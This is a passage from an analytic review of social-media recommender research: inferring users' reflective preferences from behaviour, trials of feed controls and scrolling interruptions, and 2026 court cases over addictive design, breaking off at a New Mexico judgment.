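The best-documented conflict between survey answers and retention became public through a leak. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, describe how Facebook asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad. Staff trained a model to predict which posts users would rate bad, and demoted those posts. Users then saw less objectionable content. According to an internal summary,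 the results were good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions", meaning that users opened Facebook less often.

The team then tried a version that demoted more posts, but each one less strongly. It left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it. A spokesman told Roose and colleagues that the company never changes the News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent. But Zuckerberg set a similar condition for another change, according to a memo that Hagey and Horwitz obtained. When staff proposed a wider change to how the feed treated reshared posts, he was open to testing it but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff" with meaningful social interactions.

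If platforms keep changes only when retention holds up, and publish mainly what they keep, the published record will make satisfaction and retention look more closely linked than they are. Suppose engineers test 100 changes that all improve survey answers, and half raise retention while half lower it. If the company launches and publishes only the 50 that raise retention, readers will see satisfaction and retention rise together every time. The published results could all be accurate, and they would show that some changes improve both, but readers couldn't tell from them how often users' answers conflict with the company's interest in retention.

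In 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers helps retention, although several platforms had told them privately that some of their prediction models correlated with retention. The Meta, TikTok and Kuaishou papers now provide some public evidence, reporting retention gains of 0.01% to 0.04%. Gains this small could matter to a company with a billion users, but they give it little reason to accept a noticeable loss of watch time.

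Short tests can lead a platform to reject changes that would increase use in the long run. Facebook once gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer penalties for low-quality content such as clickbait. After a month, their activity was higher by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts viewed, but after two years their activity was lower. At YouTube, demoting tabloid-style videos reduced watch time by 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months watch time had recovered and exceeded that of a comparison group. Retention and satisfaction may therefore conflict less over time than a two-week test suggests. These examples concern quality scores, though, and it is unclear whether users would also come back more often to a feed with fewer temptations.

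Outsiders have few ways to check these trials, because only the companies can run experiments across a whole platform. Independent expertise is also scarce. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals and found that 49% had at least one author with recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft through employment, funding or collaboration. Most of these articles did not disclose the ties. These ties were more common in research on why people share misinformation than in research on how platforms work. The study did not test whether the ties changed any results, and its sample leaves out computer science conferences, where company engineers openly publish under their employers' names.

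## Statistical methods for inferring reflective preferences from behaviour

Platforms get very few survey answers, but they can record what users do on every view. If engineers could infer from this behaviour which items people value on reflection, they would not need to ask so often. Researchers have proposed several methods since 2020. Each has to add an assumption, because a record of choices alone is not enough to identify those items.

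### One choice, two causes

Suppose a person's chance of clicking on an item depends on the sum of its lasting value and its immediate pull. A sum of 10 could come from a value of 8 and a pull of 2, or the reverse. After a million clicks, a platform could estimate the sum very precisely but would still know nothing about how it divides between value and pull. Statisticians call this an identification problem because the two explanations predict exactly the same data, so the platform can't distinguish them by collecting more of it.

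A platform needs a theory of how preferences produce behaviour before it can infer preferences from behaviour. Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, compare this inference with sonar. A submarine's crew can measure how long an echo takes to return, but to convert that time into a distance they need to know the speed of sound in the surrounding water, which depends on the water's temperature, pressure and salinity. Without knowing that speed, they could not learn the distance by sending more pings.

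Such a theory also affects which data are worth collecting. Some software learns to read X-rays by predicting radiologists' diagnoses. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. Yet Kleinberg et al. know of no such software that accounts for fatigue, and its developers typically don't record how long each radiologist had been working.

For a feed, the equivalent might be a record of when people act most automatically. In a laboratory experiment with a simplified recommender, time pressure seemed to make people's choices more biased. If hurry makes people more impulsive without changing what they value, an item they choose much more often in a hurry probably appeals strongly to impulse. That assumption may fail, because someone with two minutes to spare may sensibly prefer a shorter video.

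Three other methods rely on different evidence.

| Extra evidence | Assumption that separates value from pull |
|---|---|
| Ratings that users give after consuming an item | Ratings depend more on value than choices do |
| The timing of later visits | Impulse affects return visits for a shorter time than value does |
| One trusted reaction, such as pressing "See less often" | The designers know how likely users are to value an item when they react to it in this way |

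### Comparing choices with ratings

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each item two numbers for each user: its enrichment *u*, or lasting value, and its temptation *v*, or immediate appeal. The user picks the option with the highest choice score:

choice score = λu + (1 − λ)v

Here λ is the weight the user puts on enrichment when choosing. The options always include something outside the platform, such as another app, a book or sleep. The table shows an example with λ = 0.4.

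| Option | Enrichment (u) | Temptation (v) | Choice score | Enrichment the user gets if the platform recommends only this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 4.4 | 4 |
| Gossip clip | 2 | 9 | 6.2 | 2 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 4 | 4.8 | 6 |
| Outside option | 4 | 5 | 4.6 | – |

A platform that ranks by predicted clicks will recommend the gossip clip, which leaves the user with 2 units of enrichment. That is worse than recommending nothing, because the outside option gives 4. A platform that ranks by enrichment will recommend the documentary, but the user won't watch it because the documentary scores below the outside option. The best recommendation is the science show, which gives the user 6 units. Adding the documentary would make no difference, while adding the gossip clip would cut the user's enrichment to 2.

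One of the three researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix's DVD service and returned it unwatched four months later. They eventually watched it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do. In the example, the user would likewise choose the documentary over any outside option that scored below 4.4. For a student with an exam in the morning, that option might be studying, which has an enrichment of 9 but a temptation of 1, and so scores only 4.2. The student would choose even the documentary over studying, though studying would be better for them. The platform should then recommend nothing, or something dull enough to score below 4.2.

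A platform can't usually see what else a user could be doing. Anwar and colleagues prove that if it knows everything else, its best strategy is to recommend, in each round, the item that gives the user the most enrichment on average over the possible outside options. In the version they use for estimation, this average is

P(user picks the item) × u + P(user declines it) × average enrichment of the outside option

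The best item to show depends on how much the outside option's score varies, and it is not always the middle one. Suppose that score follows a bell curve around 4.6, and the outside option's average enrichment is 4. If the standard deviation is 0.25, the user would pick the documentary over the outside option 21% of the time and the science show 79% of the time. Showing the documentary would then give 4.8 units of enrichment on average, and showing the science show 5.6. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the user would pick the documentary 34% of the time, and showing it would be slightly better than showing the science show (5.4 units against 5.3).

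To use this rule, the platform has to estimate *u* and *v*, and for this it needs ratings. A rating depends on the same two numbers as a choice, but with more weight on enrichment. If that weight is 0.8, the gossip clip has a rating score of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 9 = 3.4. The platform then has two equations for two unknowns:

0.4u + 0.6v = 6.2

0.8u + 0.2v = 3.4

The only solution is u = 2 and v = 9. If people gave ratings as impulsively as they make choices, the two equations would be the same and the method would fail. The assumption that rating involves more reflection is plausible, though less so when the question appears the moment a video ends.

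The platform also has to learn the weights. If the weight in ratings were 0.6 instead of 0.8, the same two scores would imply u = −2.2 and v = 11.8, and the platform would judge the clip harmful rather than mildly worthwhile. Anwar and colleagues narrow the possibilities by assuming that a few shared features describe all users and items, but they don't prove that the data then determine the weights.

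Their assumptions about outside options are also strong. The platform must know how enriching those options are on average, which the researchers think it could learn from short surveys. It must also treat an outside option's enrichment as unrelated to its choice score. But enrichment is part of the choice score, so the two are unrelated only if temptation falls by the right amount as enrichment rises.

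The model fits services such as YouTube and Netflix, where people choose what to watch, better than it fits X or Instagram, where they consume a post almost as soon as it appears. It may therefore be least useful for endless feeds, where users make hardly any observable choices.

### Simulated users and reconstructed film choices

Anwar and colleagues simulated 1,000 users who each made 75 choices, with 250 items on the platform and 100 outside options. A typical user put about a quarter of the weight on enrichment when choosing and three quarters when rating. The first 25 rounds offered random items to generate data. In the remaining 50 rounds, one of five algorithms picked 15 items per round. The new method gave users more enrichment than ranking by clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone, even when it had to estimate *u* and *v*.

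Ranking by clicks did better than ranking by ratings or by enrichment alone when the outside options were more tempting and less enriching than the platform's items, because it kept users on the platform. The researchers give the example of a user who would otherwise be gambling online. Cat videos offer this user little, but they are better than gambling, and a lecture on language models would not hold the user's attention.

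The simulated users behave exactly as the model assumes, so a method built on that model ought to perform best. Still, the simulations show that the estimates can be accurate enough to help if the model is right.

A second test used MovieLens, an archive of 32 million film ratings from about 201,000 people. The archive doesn't record recommendations or clicks, so the researchers treated each rating as a choice and used the rating dates to simulate the recommendations the person might have seen at the time. They counted films outside their sample as outside options. But people don't necessarily rate films in the order they chose to watch them.

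They also assumed that MovieLens ratings reflect enrichment only. They then estimated how tempting each film was, treated these estimates as true, and simulated 50 further choices per user. Their method again beat ranking by ratings and ranking by clicks. The simulated users have more realistic tastes in this test, but it can't show whether real viewers would have found the recommended films more enriching.

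### Inferring value from return visits

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, do without ratings and look at when people come back. The four researchers, all at Meta, reason that a worthwhile visit gives people a lasting reason to return, while an impulsive one has only a brief effect. They use a Hawkes process, a type of model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. Seismologists use such models for aftershocks. For a user of a platform:

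rate of visits = μ + Σ (α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s))

The sum covers all past visits, and *s* is the time since each one. The base rate μ is how often the user would visit without any effect from past sessions. α₁ is the average number of extra visits that a session directly triggers through impulse, and α₂ is the average number it directly triggers through value. Both depend on what the user saw in that session. β₁ and β₂ are how quickly the impulse and value effects fade, and β₁ is larger than β₂ under the assumption that impulse fades faster.

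The table compares two invented sessions, with time in days and the researchers' simulation settings of β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1. The moreish session has α₁ = 0.4 and α₂ = 0.1, and the valuable one has α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.4.

| Time since the session | Extra visits per day after the moreish session | Extra visits per day after the valuable session |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| 12 hours | 0.28 | 0.30 |
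| 1 day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 2 days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

A moreish session and a valuable one each directly trigger half an extra visit on average, so counting visits would not distinguish them. The timing of those visits does, because the moreish session brings people back within hours and the valuable one over the next few days.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, given enough data, a standard statistical method recovers both effects. The proof requires that the two effects fade at different speeds, that sessions vary enough in content, and that what the feed shows doesn't depend on when the user visited before. A feed that learns from each visit doesn't meet the last condition.

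The model has been tested only on artificial data generated from the model itself. When moreishness and value conflicted even slightly, ranking by engagement gave the simulated user about half the value that ranking by estimated value did. The estimates became worse as the two fading speeds got closer. That experiment used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, or about a million visits by one user. Someone who opened an app 20 times a day would need 140 years to make that many visits. The researchers suggest that a platform could pool data from similar users, which would help only if those users value the same things.

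### Whether coming back shows that a visit was worthwhile

The proof establishes that a platform can separate an effect that fades quickly from one that fades slowly, but not that the slow effect is value. Habit could also fade slowly. In the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people who had been paid to use the apps less still used them less up to six weeks after the payments ended. If moreish videos build a habit that lasts for weeks, the model will count some of that habit as value. If the habit fades more slowly than the effect of value, the model will label habit as value and value as habit. A platform that relied on the model would then promote whatever was most habit-forming.

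Defenders of the method can reasonably reply that the model estimates how the *content* of a session changes later visits. A commuter who opens the app at every bus stop, whatever it showed the day before, mainly raises the base rate of visits, as does someone who returns because all their friends are there. Habit biases the estimates only if some content builds it more strongly than other content. The phone experiment measured time in apps, not what people saw there, so it can't show how serious this problem is.

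Agarwal and colleagues accept that people may keep returning to a platform that doesn't serve their long-term goals, and they leave out addictive use that has little to do with people's experience on the platform. They still expect their method to be more informative on average than engagement, and cite earlier studies in which value and long-term retention were correlated. Meta's survey results offer little support for this. Answers about whether a video was worth the user's time did not help predict who would return the next day, though one day may be too short for the difference to appear.

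The method can also miss value. A cyclist who fixes a bicycle using a clear tutorial has no reason to return, whereas confusing tutorials can lengthen a single session and bring the cyclist back evening after evening.

Heavy use also makes preferences harder to infer. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models users who visit more often when recommendations are useful enough, but whose interest runs down as they consume more. If real users are like this, someone may visit less because they are tired of the platform, even though each recommendation was good. An analyst whose model leaves out this fatigue would conclude that the recommendations were poor.

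Return visits are also safer to use as evidence of what users value than as a target to maximise. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a platform could maximise its daily users by making each session moreish enough to trigger the next. They therefore use visits only to estimate value, and then rank items by that estimate.

### Using one trusted reaction as an anchor

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) start from an "anchor", a single reaction whose meaning they are willing to assume. They apply this to the notifications that Twitter's algorithm sent to recommend tweets. Their anchor is a click on "See less often", and they assume that users never click it on a notification they value.

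A simplified example with invented numbers shows how button presses can be used to interpret other reactions, such as replies. Suppose users value half of all notifications and press the button on 1% of the total, always on ones they don't value. They therefore press it on 2% of the notifications they don't value. If they press it on only 0.2% of the notifications they reply to, about a tenth of those must be unwanted (0.2 ÷ 2). A reply therefore implies a 90% chance that the user valued the notification, an estimate that didn't require anyone to decide how much a reply should count.

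The same calculation fails for clicks, because people often click to find out what a notification is about and only then ask for fewer like it. If they pressed the button on 3% of the notifications they clicked on, the calculated chance that a clicked notification was unwanted would be 150%. Milli and colleagues' simplest model had this kind of problem, and nearly all its estimated probabilities of value were negative. Their second model accounted for some actions requiring others, such as opening a notification before replying to it. This removed most of the negative values, but most reactions still seemed to make it less likely that the user valued the notification. Their third model corrected this by also allowing clicking on or opening a notification to directly increase the chance that the user pressed the button. The table compares the second and third models.

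| Behaviour | Estimated chance of value without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking on the notification | 32% | 65% |
| Watching the video | 25% | 77% |
| Replying | 57% | 93% |
| Spending more than 12 seconds on the tweet | 25% | 95% |

Unlike a weighted sum such as X's, the model can also learn from combinations of behaviour. If someone opened Twitter from a notification and then stayed active for a long time, the estimated chance that they valued the notification was 91%. If they clicked on it when they were already in the app and then stayed active for just as long, the estimate was only 64%, presumably because they might have stayed anyway.

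The correction needs an estimate of how often people click on notifications they value and on ones they don't. To get it, the researchers compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the others. They acknowledge that if the algorithm had learned to attract clicks, some of the extra clicks on the notifications it chose would have nothing to do with value. The method would then attribute those clicks to value, the mistake it was meant to avoid.

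The anchor also works poorly for temptation goods, because people have little reason to ask for less of something while they are enjoying it. They are likely to spend a long time on it, and in the model, 12 seconds of attention counts as slightly better evidence of value than a reply. A video that someone can't stop watching and later regrets could therefore score very well.

Designers could choose a different anchor. Milli and colleagues stress that this choice partly defines "value". They advise against using likes, because people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation. For temptation, next-morning reports of regret might work better, if enough people provided them.

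The researchers fitted the model to three days of notification data covering millions of users and checked that the results looked plausible, for example that a like was better evidence of value than a click. They deliberately did not report effects on engagement, since a measure meant to differ from engagement shouldn't be judged by it. But they also did not report effects on users' satisfaction, so it is unknown whether people would have preferred the notifications the model rated highly. They suggest comparing the model's estimates with survey answers, and revising it if more users complain or leave after a platform starts using it.

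### A test with film fans

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, did try a related method on real users, though it asks people what they want instead of inferring it. Users type a request such as "I want to see respectful posts with a different perspective than mine". The system adds a term to the usual ranking formula:

score = usual score + weight × predicted satisfaction with the item, given the request

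The researchers first used a language model to judge how well films matched 220,000 simulated requests. They then trained a faster model to imitate those judgements, so that a platform would not have to run a large model on every item for each request.

In a study with 19 users of the film-rating site Letterboxd, participants felt more in control of their recommendations, and more satisfied with them, than they did with traditional controls, and engagement did not fall. The sample is very small, and choosing a film is a slower decision than swiping to the next video. Users can also be satisfied with a list without watching the films on it, as the unwatched *Lawrence of Arabia* shows. The formula offers some protection against this, because the usual score still favours items the user is likely to choose.

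Anwar and colleagues suggest letting users choose at the outset between their system and an engagement-based one. They expect users to pick theirs every time, because it is designed to serve the preferences people have when they choose in advance. A platform could offer that choice to a random group of users and later ask both them and the users who weren't offered it how they felt about their time on the platform. If people turned the new system down, or chose it and were no happier with their time, the platform would have reason to doubt its estimates of enrichment.

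## Trials of tools that let users steer or interrupt their feeds

Anwar and colleagues expect people to choose a feed that puts enrichment ahead of clicks. An experiment with news articles gives some idea of how people react to such recommendations, although the researchers assigned the recommendations at random instead of letting people choose.

### Recommending what people would ideally read

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues showed 898 people 52 social media posts linking to news articles. Participants rated how much they "actually" wanted to read each article and how much they would "ideally" want to. The researchers then trained models to predict both ratings for ten of the articles from people's reactions to the other 42 posts, such as wanting to save an article for later.

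In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to the 42 posts, and each received one of the remaining ten articles as a recommendation. Some got the article that the models predicted they would actually most want to read, some got the one the models predicted they would ideally most want to read, and some got a random one. The main comparison covers 2,504 people for whom the predictions of actual and ideal preferences led to different recommendations. The recommendation based on ideal preferences was more often an article with personal finance tips, and the one based on actual preferences was more often a story about a paternity scandal.

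Participants had to choose between the recommended article and a random one from the ten. Whatever they chose, they then read the recommended article, so that the researchers could compare everyone's reactions.

| Measure (seven-point scales except the first) | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
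| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People who received ideal recommendations also said they would pay 19% more a month for the service, though nobody had to pay. Both kinds of recommendation did better than random ones on every measure.

These results look more like temptation than those of the Twitter audit or the Bluesky trial, where the engagement-ranked posts were often unpleasant. People got more enjoyment from the articles they actually wanted than from those they ideally wanted, but felt less well off for having read them. However, asking what people "ideally" want encourages respectable answers. Someone who thinks they ought to read about pensions may say, for the same reason, that doing so made them better off.

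People also have to read an article to benefit from it. If the lowest point on the scale means no benefit and people read only the articles they chose, the average benefit would be almost the same for actual recommendations (0.52 × 2.20 = 1.14 points) and ideal ones (0.40 × 2.91 = 1.16). A platform that recommended only what people would ideally read might therefore do them little good, like the documentary that the user in Anwar and colleagues' model never watches.

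### Turning a written wish into a ranking

Khambatta and colleagues had to infer people's ideals from their reactions. Language models now let users describe what they want in their own words. CTRL-Rec, a system by Carroll and colleagues, adds a term for the user's request to the usual ranking score, and the effect of the request depends on that term's weight.

Under X's August weights, the quarrel about cyclists scored 0.247 and the repair guide 0.157. Suppose the cyclist writes "more repair advice, fewer arguments", and the model predicts a satisfaction of 0.9 with the guide and 0.1 with the quarrel. If the request has a weight of 0.05, the quarrel still ranks first, with 0.252 to the guide's 0.202. At a weight of 0.15, the guide leads with 0.292 to 0.262, and the order changes at about 0.11. A platform could therefore accept every request but set the weight too low for most of them to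 change the ranking. Carroll and colleagues suggest that users could set the weight themselves.

The system represents each request and each item as a list of numbers, and multiplies the two lists to predict satisfaction. It can prepare the items' lists in advance, so each request needs only one language-model computation. This lets it search the whole catalogue, whereas a tool that only reorders a finished feed can't add items the engagement model left out.

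In one trial, 19 Letterboxd users spent eight minutes using genre and decade filters to look for films, and another eight minutes using the same filters plus written requests. On seven-point scales, written requests raised their sense of control from 4.4 to 5.4 and their satisfaction from 4.9 to 5.7. They marked 16% of the recommended films as interesting, compared with 14% without requests, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the researchers gave the request 99.5% of the weight in the ranking, the trial doesn't show how satisfied people would be if a platform gave engagement more weight.

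### Feeds built around a purpose or a set of values

El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *BONSAI*, went further by leaving the user's clicks out of the ranking. In their system, the user describes what a feed is for, and a language model suggests sources and rules, which the user can edit. The model then scores every post from 0 to 10 against the rules and discards those that score zero. The user also sets how much relevance, recency and popularity count in the final order.

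Fifteen Bluesky users, all but one of them academics, tried the system for a median of 11 days in the summer of 2025. They built 36 feeds, mostly to follow particular topics or to filter out politics and hostility. Other people checked a sample of posts from 14 of the feeds and judged that 70% were relevant to the user's request and 7% should have been excluded.

Some participants felt freer because a like or a reply no longer changed what they would see next. They didn't have to withhold clicks to shape their feeds, which is a burden on users in Shirali's model. But they had to put in a different kind of effort. Four participants kept refining their feeds and found it worthwhile, and five were content after minimal edits. The other six found their first feed inadequate and either gave up on it or built a new one. One participant remarked that they hoped to gain time but would also have to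 spend it.

People also struggled to put some wishes into words. One could not describe their sense of humour. Another wanted to see less about a war that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write that down when others had to live through it. The trial had no comparison group and an unusual sample, so it shows that some people can build a feed they like, but not how common such people are.

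Sliders let users adjust their feeds without writing anything. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* describes a system in which a language model rates each post on X from 0 to 6 for each of 19 values, and users give each value a weight between −1 and 1. If someone sets caring to 1 and reputation to −0.5, an appeal for a sick neighbour rated 5 for caring and 0 for reputation scores 5. A post advertising its writer's own generosity might be rated 4 for caring and 6 for reputation, which would give it a score of (4 × 1) + (6 × −0.5) = 1.

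The researchers tested whether people could recognise the re-ranked feeds. In the first experiment, 141 American X users saw two unlabelled versions of their own feed, one ranked by a value that mattered to them and one by X. They identified the value-ranked feed 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the second, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, and those who moved several recognised it 61.5% of the time. Each experiment took a single session, and the researchers measured recognition and effort but not whether people preferred the new feed or would keep using it.

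Among the 47 people who could move all the sliders, X's own ranking contained more posts expressing pleasure and novelty than any other value. Epstein and colleagues found that X amplified rule-following and tradition, which sound less like temptation. But they measured what the ranking added to the posts available from followed accounts, whereas these figures describe the whole feed. The users' settings mainly brought in posts about other people's welfare. These did not displace posts about pleasure, because the new ranking favoured posts that expressed any value over posts that expressed none.

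### Pop-ups, vibrations and black screens

None of these steering tools helps someone who likes everything in the feed but wants to stop. An interruption gives the user a moment to decide whether to continue, without changing the content.

In *Can't Stop*, Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026) compared three interruptions over seven days on the phones of 104 people in the United States and Britain. After someone had scrolled through short videos on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook or YouTube for 15 minutes straight, an app started one of the three at random. One was a pop-up that suggested taking a break, which users could dismiss. Another was a vibration that grew stronger and more frequent over three and a half minutes. The third covered the screen with dark spots over the same period. When people stopped scrolling, they rated the interruption on usefulness, satisfaction, control, fit with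 their goals and how much they resented it.

| Interruption | Median time until people stopped | Average rating (0 to 1) | Stopping time after which ratings were clearly lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up | 7 seconds | 0.48 | 62 seconds |
| Vibration | 28 seconds | 0.42 | 66 seconds |
| Dark spots | 56 seconds | 0.39 | 163 seconds |

Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off between stopping people quickly and giving them a good experience. Their averages don't support this, because the pop-up stopped people fastest and also had the highest rating. Among people who kept scrolling, ratings of the spots held up longest. But someone who ignores a pop-up for a minute probably didn't want to stop, so the low rating may not reflect a fault in the pop-up.

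Kleinberg and colleagues argued that if many users leave as soon as a break appears, the content before it was probably moreish. A median of seven seconds fits that description. But participants also had a financial reason to stop, because they earned about 50 pence for each questionnaire, which appeared only once they had stopped scrolling. The trial had no condition without an interruption, so it can't show how much scrolling any of the interruptions prevented. It tested the spots only weakly, because 90% of them appeared in the last 30 seconds, after most people had already stopped.

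People with low self-control stopped sooner with the pop-up than with the vibration, while for people with high self-control the two worked about equally well. Subtle interruptions may therefore be least useful to the people who most need help. These results come from people who stayed in the study. Of 792 people who registered, 524 never installed the app, and only 104 of the 214 who completed the week encountered all three interruptions.

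A laboratory trial provides better evidence that people can be more willing to use one interruption than another that works about as well. In *Seeing Your Mindless Face*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) let 84 young adults in South Korea watch YouTube Shorts for up to 30 minutes. After every 20 videos, a screen appeared for five seconds, showing a selfie taken earlier, a live picture from the phone's camera, the person's name or nothing.

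| Five-second screen | Average number of Shorts watched | Intention to use the app (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Selfie | 53.6 | 4.02 |
| Black screen | 56.6 | 5.67 |
| Live camera | 61.3 | 4.55 |
| Name | 94.4 | 4.50 |

The selfie group watched the fewest videos but was the least willing to use the app. The difference in videos watched between the selfie and black-screen groups could easily be due to chance, so a designer could perhaps choose the black screen and lose nothing. Kim and colleagues had meant the black screen as a neutral comparison, but participants saw their faces reflected in it and said this brought them back to reality. It is unknown whether the black screen would still do this after a hundred interruptions, and it wouldn't work in a dark bedroom, where users couldn't see their reflection.

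Both trials measured how soon people stopped or how much they watched, without separating wanted viewing from unwanted. MyTime, an earlier tool, came closer by letting people say which apps they considered a poor use of time. According to El Malki and colleagues, its users spent 21% less time in those apps and as much time as before in the apps they valued.

### Controls that platforms have released

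In December 2025, Instagram introduced Your Algorithm, a control that shows users an AI-generated summary of the topics behind their recommendations and lets them ask for more or less of any topic (Instagram, *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm*, 2025). It at first covered only Reels, Instagram's short videos, but was extended to the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June.

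Threads, Meta's text-based network, added a similar feature in February 2026. According to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026), a user writes a public post beginning "Dear Algo" and says what they want to see more or less of, and the feed changes for three days. Meta offered it first in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand.

That design suits someone who wants more posts about basketball during a game better than someone fighting temptation. The request expires within days, and everyone can read it, so few people would use it to admit that they can't stop watching videos about gambling.

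Instagram's control keeps requests private but limits what users can ask for. When a reporter tried it in January 2026 for Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, the feed seemed to adjust quickly, but there was no way to ask for fewer ads. In June, another reporter asked for "posts from people I follow" and got no results, according to Engadget's *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said the company was working on letting users request people, moods and types of content.

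Many users apparently want something simpler. When Mosseri announced tests of new gestures and buttons for the control, the most popular comments asked for a feed of followed accounts only, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Instagram запускає функції Reels, які ніхто не просив*. Instagram has such a feed, but it isn't the default. *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* (Constantin, 2026) reports Mosseri's claim that engagement can fall by half on a chronological feed and that satisfaction drops sharply. In Meta's 2020 experiments with partly chronological feeds, which El Malki and colleagues cite, time spent fell by only 10% on Instagram and 20% on Facebook. These figures aren't directly comparable with Mosseri's, because they measure different things and Instagram now recommends far more posts from strangers. Even if average satisfaction falls, the people who ask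 for a chronological feed may be happier with one.

There is almost no evidence that people use the new controls. Neither Instagram's nor Meta's announcement includes any figures. Social Media Today predicted in January that few people would adjust their topics, since most just want to open the app and scroll, but this was a journalist's opinion. Research cited by Carroll and colleagues found that people rarely use older controls, such as "See less often" buttons, and that these controls often don't work.

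### Few users, weak moments and wishful requests

Low use is a serious objection to these tools, because a control that hardly anyone uses leaves nearly everyone with the default feed. El Malki and colleagues warn of "user agency theatre", in which companies point to seldom-used features as a reason to keep their profitable algorithms. But research on older controls suggests that use is low partly because people give up on controls that have no effect. One participant in the Bonsai trial had muted 30 keywords on Bluesky and still saw political posts. Guidance may also matter, since most people in Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment set themselves time limits when a survey took them through the steps. A platform could ask new users what they want from the feed instead of waiting for them to find an icon.

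Tempted users can also undo their own requests. Meinhardt and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people dismissed timers, disabled reminders and abandoned apps that locked them out. Instagram's tests could make this problem worse. One puts buttons under a video for saying whether users want more like it. Someone who presses "more" on the fortieth clip of the night may be acting on the same impulse that kept them watching. A request typed before opening the feed would be better evidence of what they want on reflection.

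Platforms could protect such requests by making them easier to tighten than to loosen. A student's request for no repair videos until an exam is over could take effect at once, while cancelling it could take until the next morning. People in the phone experiment had to wait a day for changes to their limits, but no trial of the feed tools described here has tested such a delay. The student would also need a control that accepts conditions. CTRL-Rec is intended to handle requests such as no political content after 8 p.m., whereas a list of topics would treat the student and the cyclist with a broken bicycle alike.

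People can also request articles that suit the person they would like to be, rather than articles they will read. In the news experiment, 60% of the people offered an ideal recommendation preferred a random article. But those who received ideal recommendations felt better off after reading them. A platform could show users how often they skip what they asked for and let them decide whether to change the request or keep trying.

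That last decision is a good reason to leave the choice with users. The record of skipped articles looks the same for someone who has lost interest in serious news and someone who still wants to read more of it, and only the user can say which is true. Khambatta and colleagues point out that nudging people towards better choices usually requires an expert to decide what is better for everyone, although people's ideals differ. With their own controls, users can ask for more or fewer celebrity stories without having to persuade the platform's staff that the request is good for them.

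## Evidence in court and in regulation of addictive design

Platforms decide which controls to offer and which feed people get by default, but during 2026 American courts began to impose changes on behalf of users under 18. The trials also made public what Meta's staff had written to one another about notifications, ranking and late-night use. This evidence needs as much care as the companies' own experiments, because lawyers choose documents to win a case, and judges and juries must decide even when scientists disagree.

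### The Los Angeles verdict

The first jury to decide such a case heard the claims of one woman, now 20, identified in court papers as K.G.M. According to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, she said that using Instagram and YouTube from a young age had become addictive and contributed to depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. Her lawyers accused Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, of negligence and of failing to warn users about the risks. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial.

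On 25 March 2026 the jury found both companies liable. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. Meta's share is $4.2 million and YouTube's is $1.8 million. The jurors deliberated for nine days and were not unanimous.

FOX 11's *Jury announces verdict in LA social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that the companies questioned whether "social media addiction" is a scientifically valid condition and suggested that alleged abuse by K.G.M.'s parents caused her problems. The first argument has some support, since heavy use differs from clinical addiction. But the case was about negligence and harm, and a product can harm someone who has no recognised disorder.

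The verdict concerns one person, K.G.M., and its 70/30 split divides the blame between two companies. It doesn't estimate how much of her illness came from the apps and how much from her family or anything else. The jury also considered several features together. Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case* lists endless scrolling, recommendations and notifications among them. The verdict therefore doesn't show whether a different ranking would have spared her any harm.

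In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused the companies a new trial. She wrote that there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content found on that platform", according to CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case*. Scientific American (2026) reported in August that both companies had appealed. Legal Reader counts more than 3,300 similar cases in California's state courts and 2,400 in federal court.

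### What Meta's staff wrote

New Mexico's case against Meta produced a more detailed public record. Judge Bryan Biedscheid of the First Judicial District Court in Santa Fe set out the evidence in his *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, issued on 6 August 2026.

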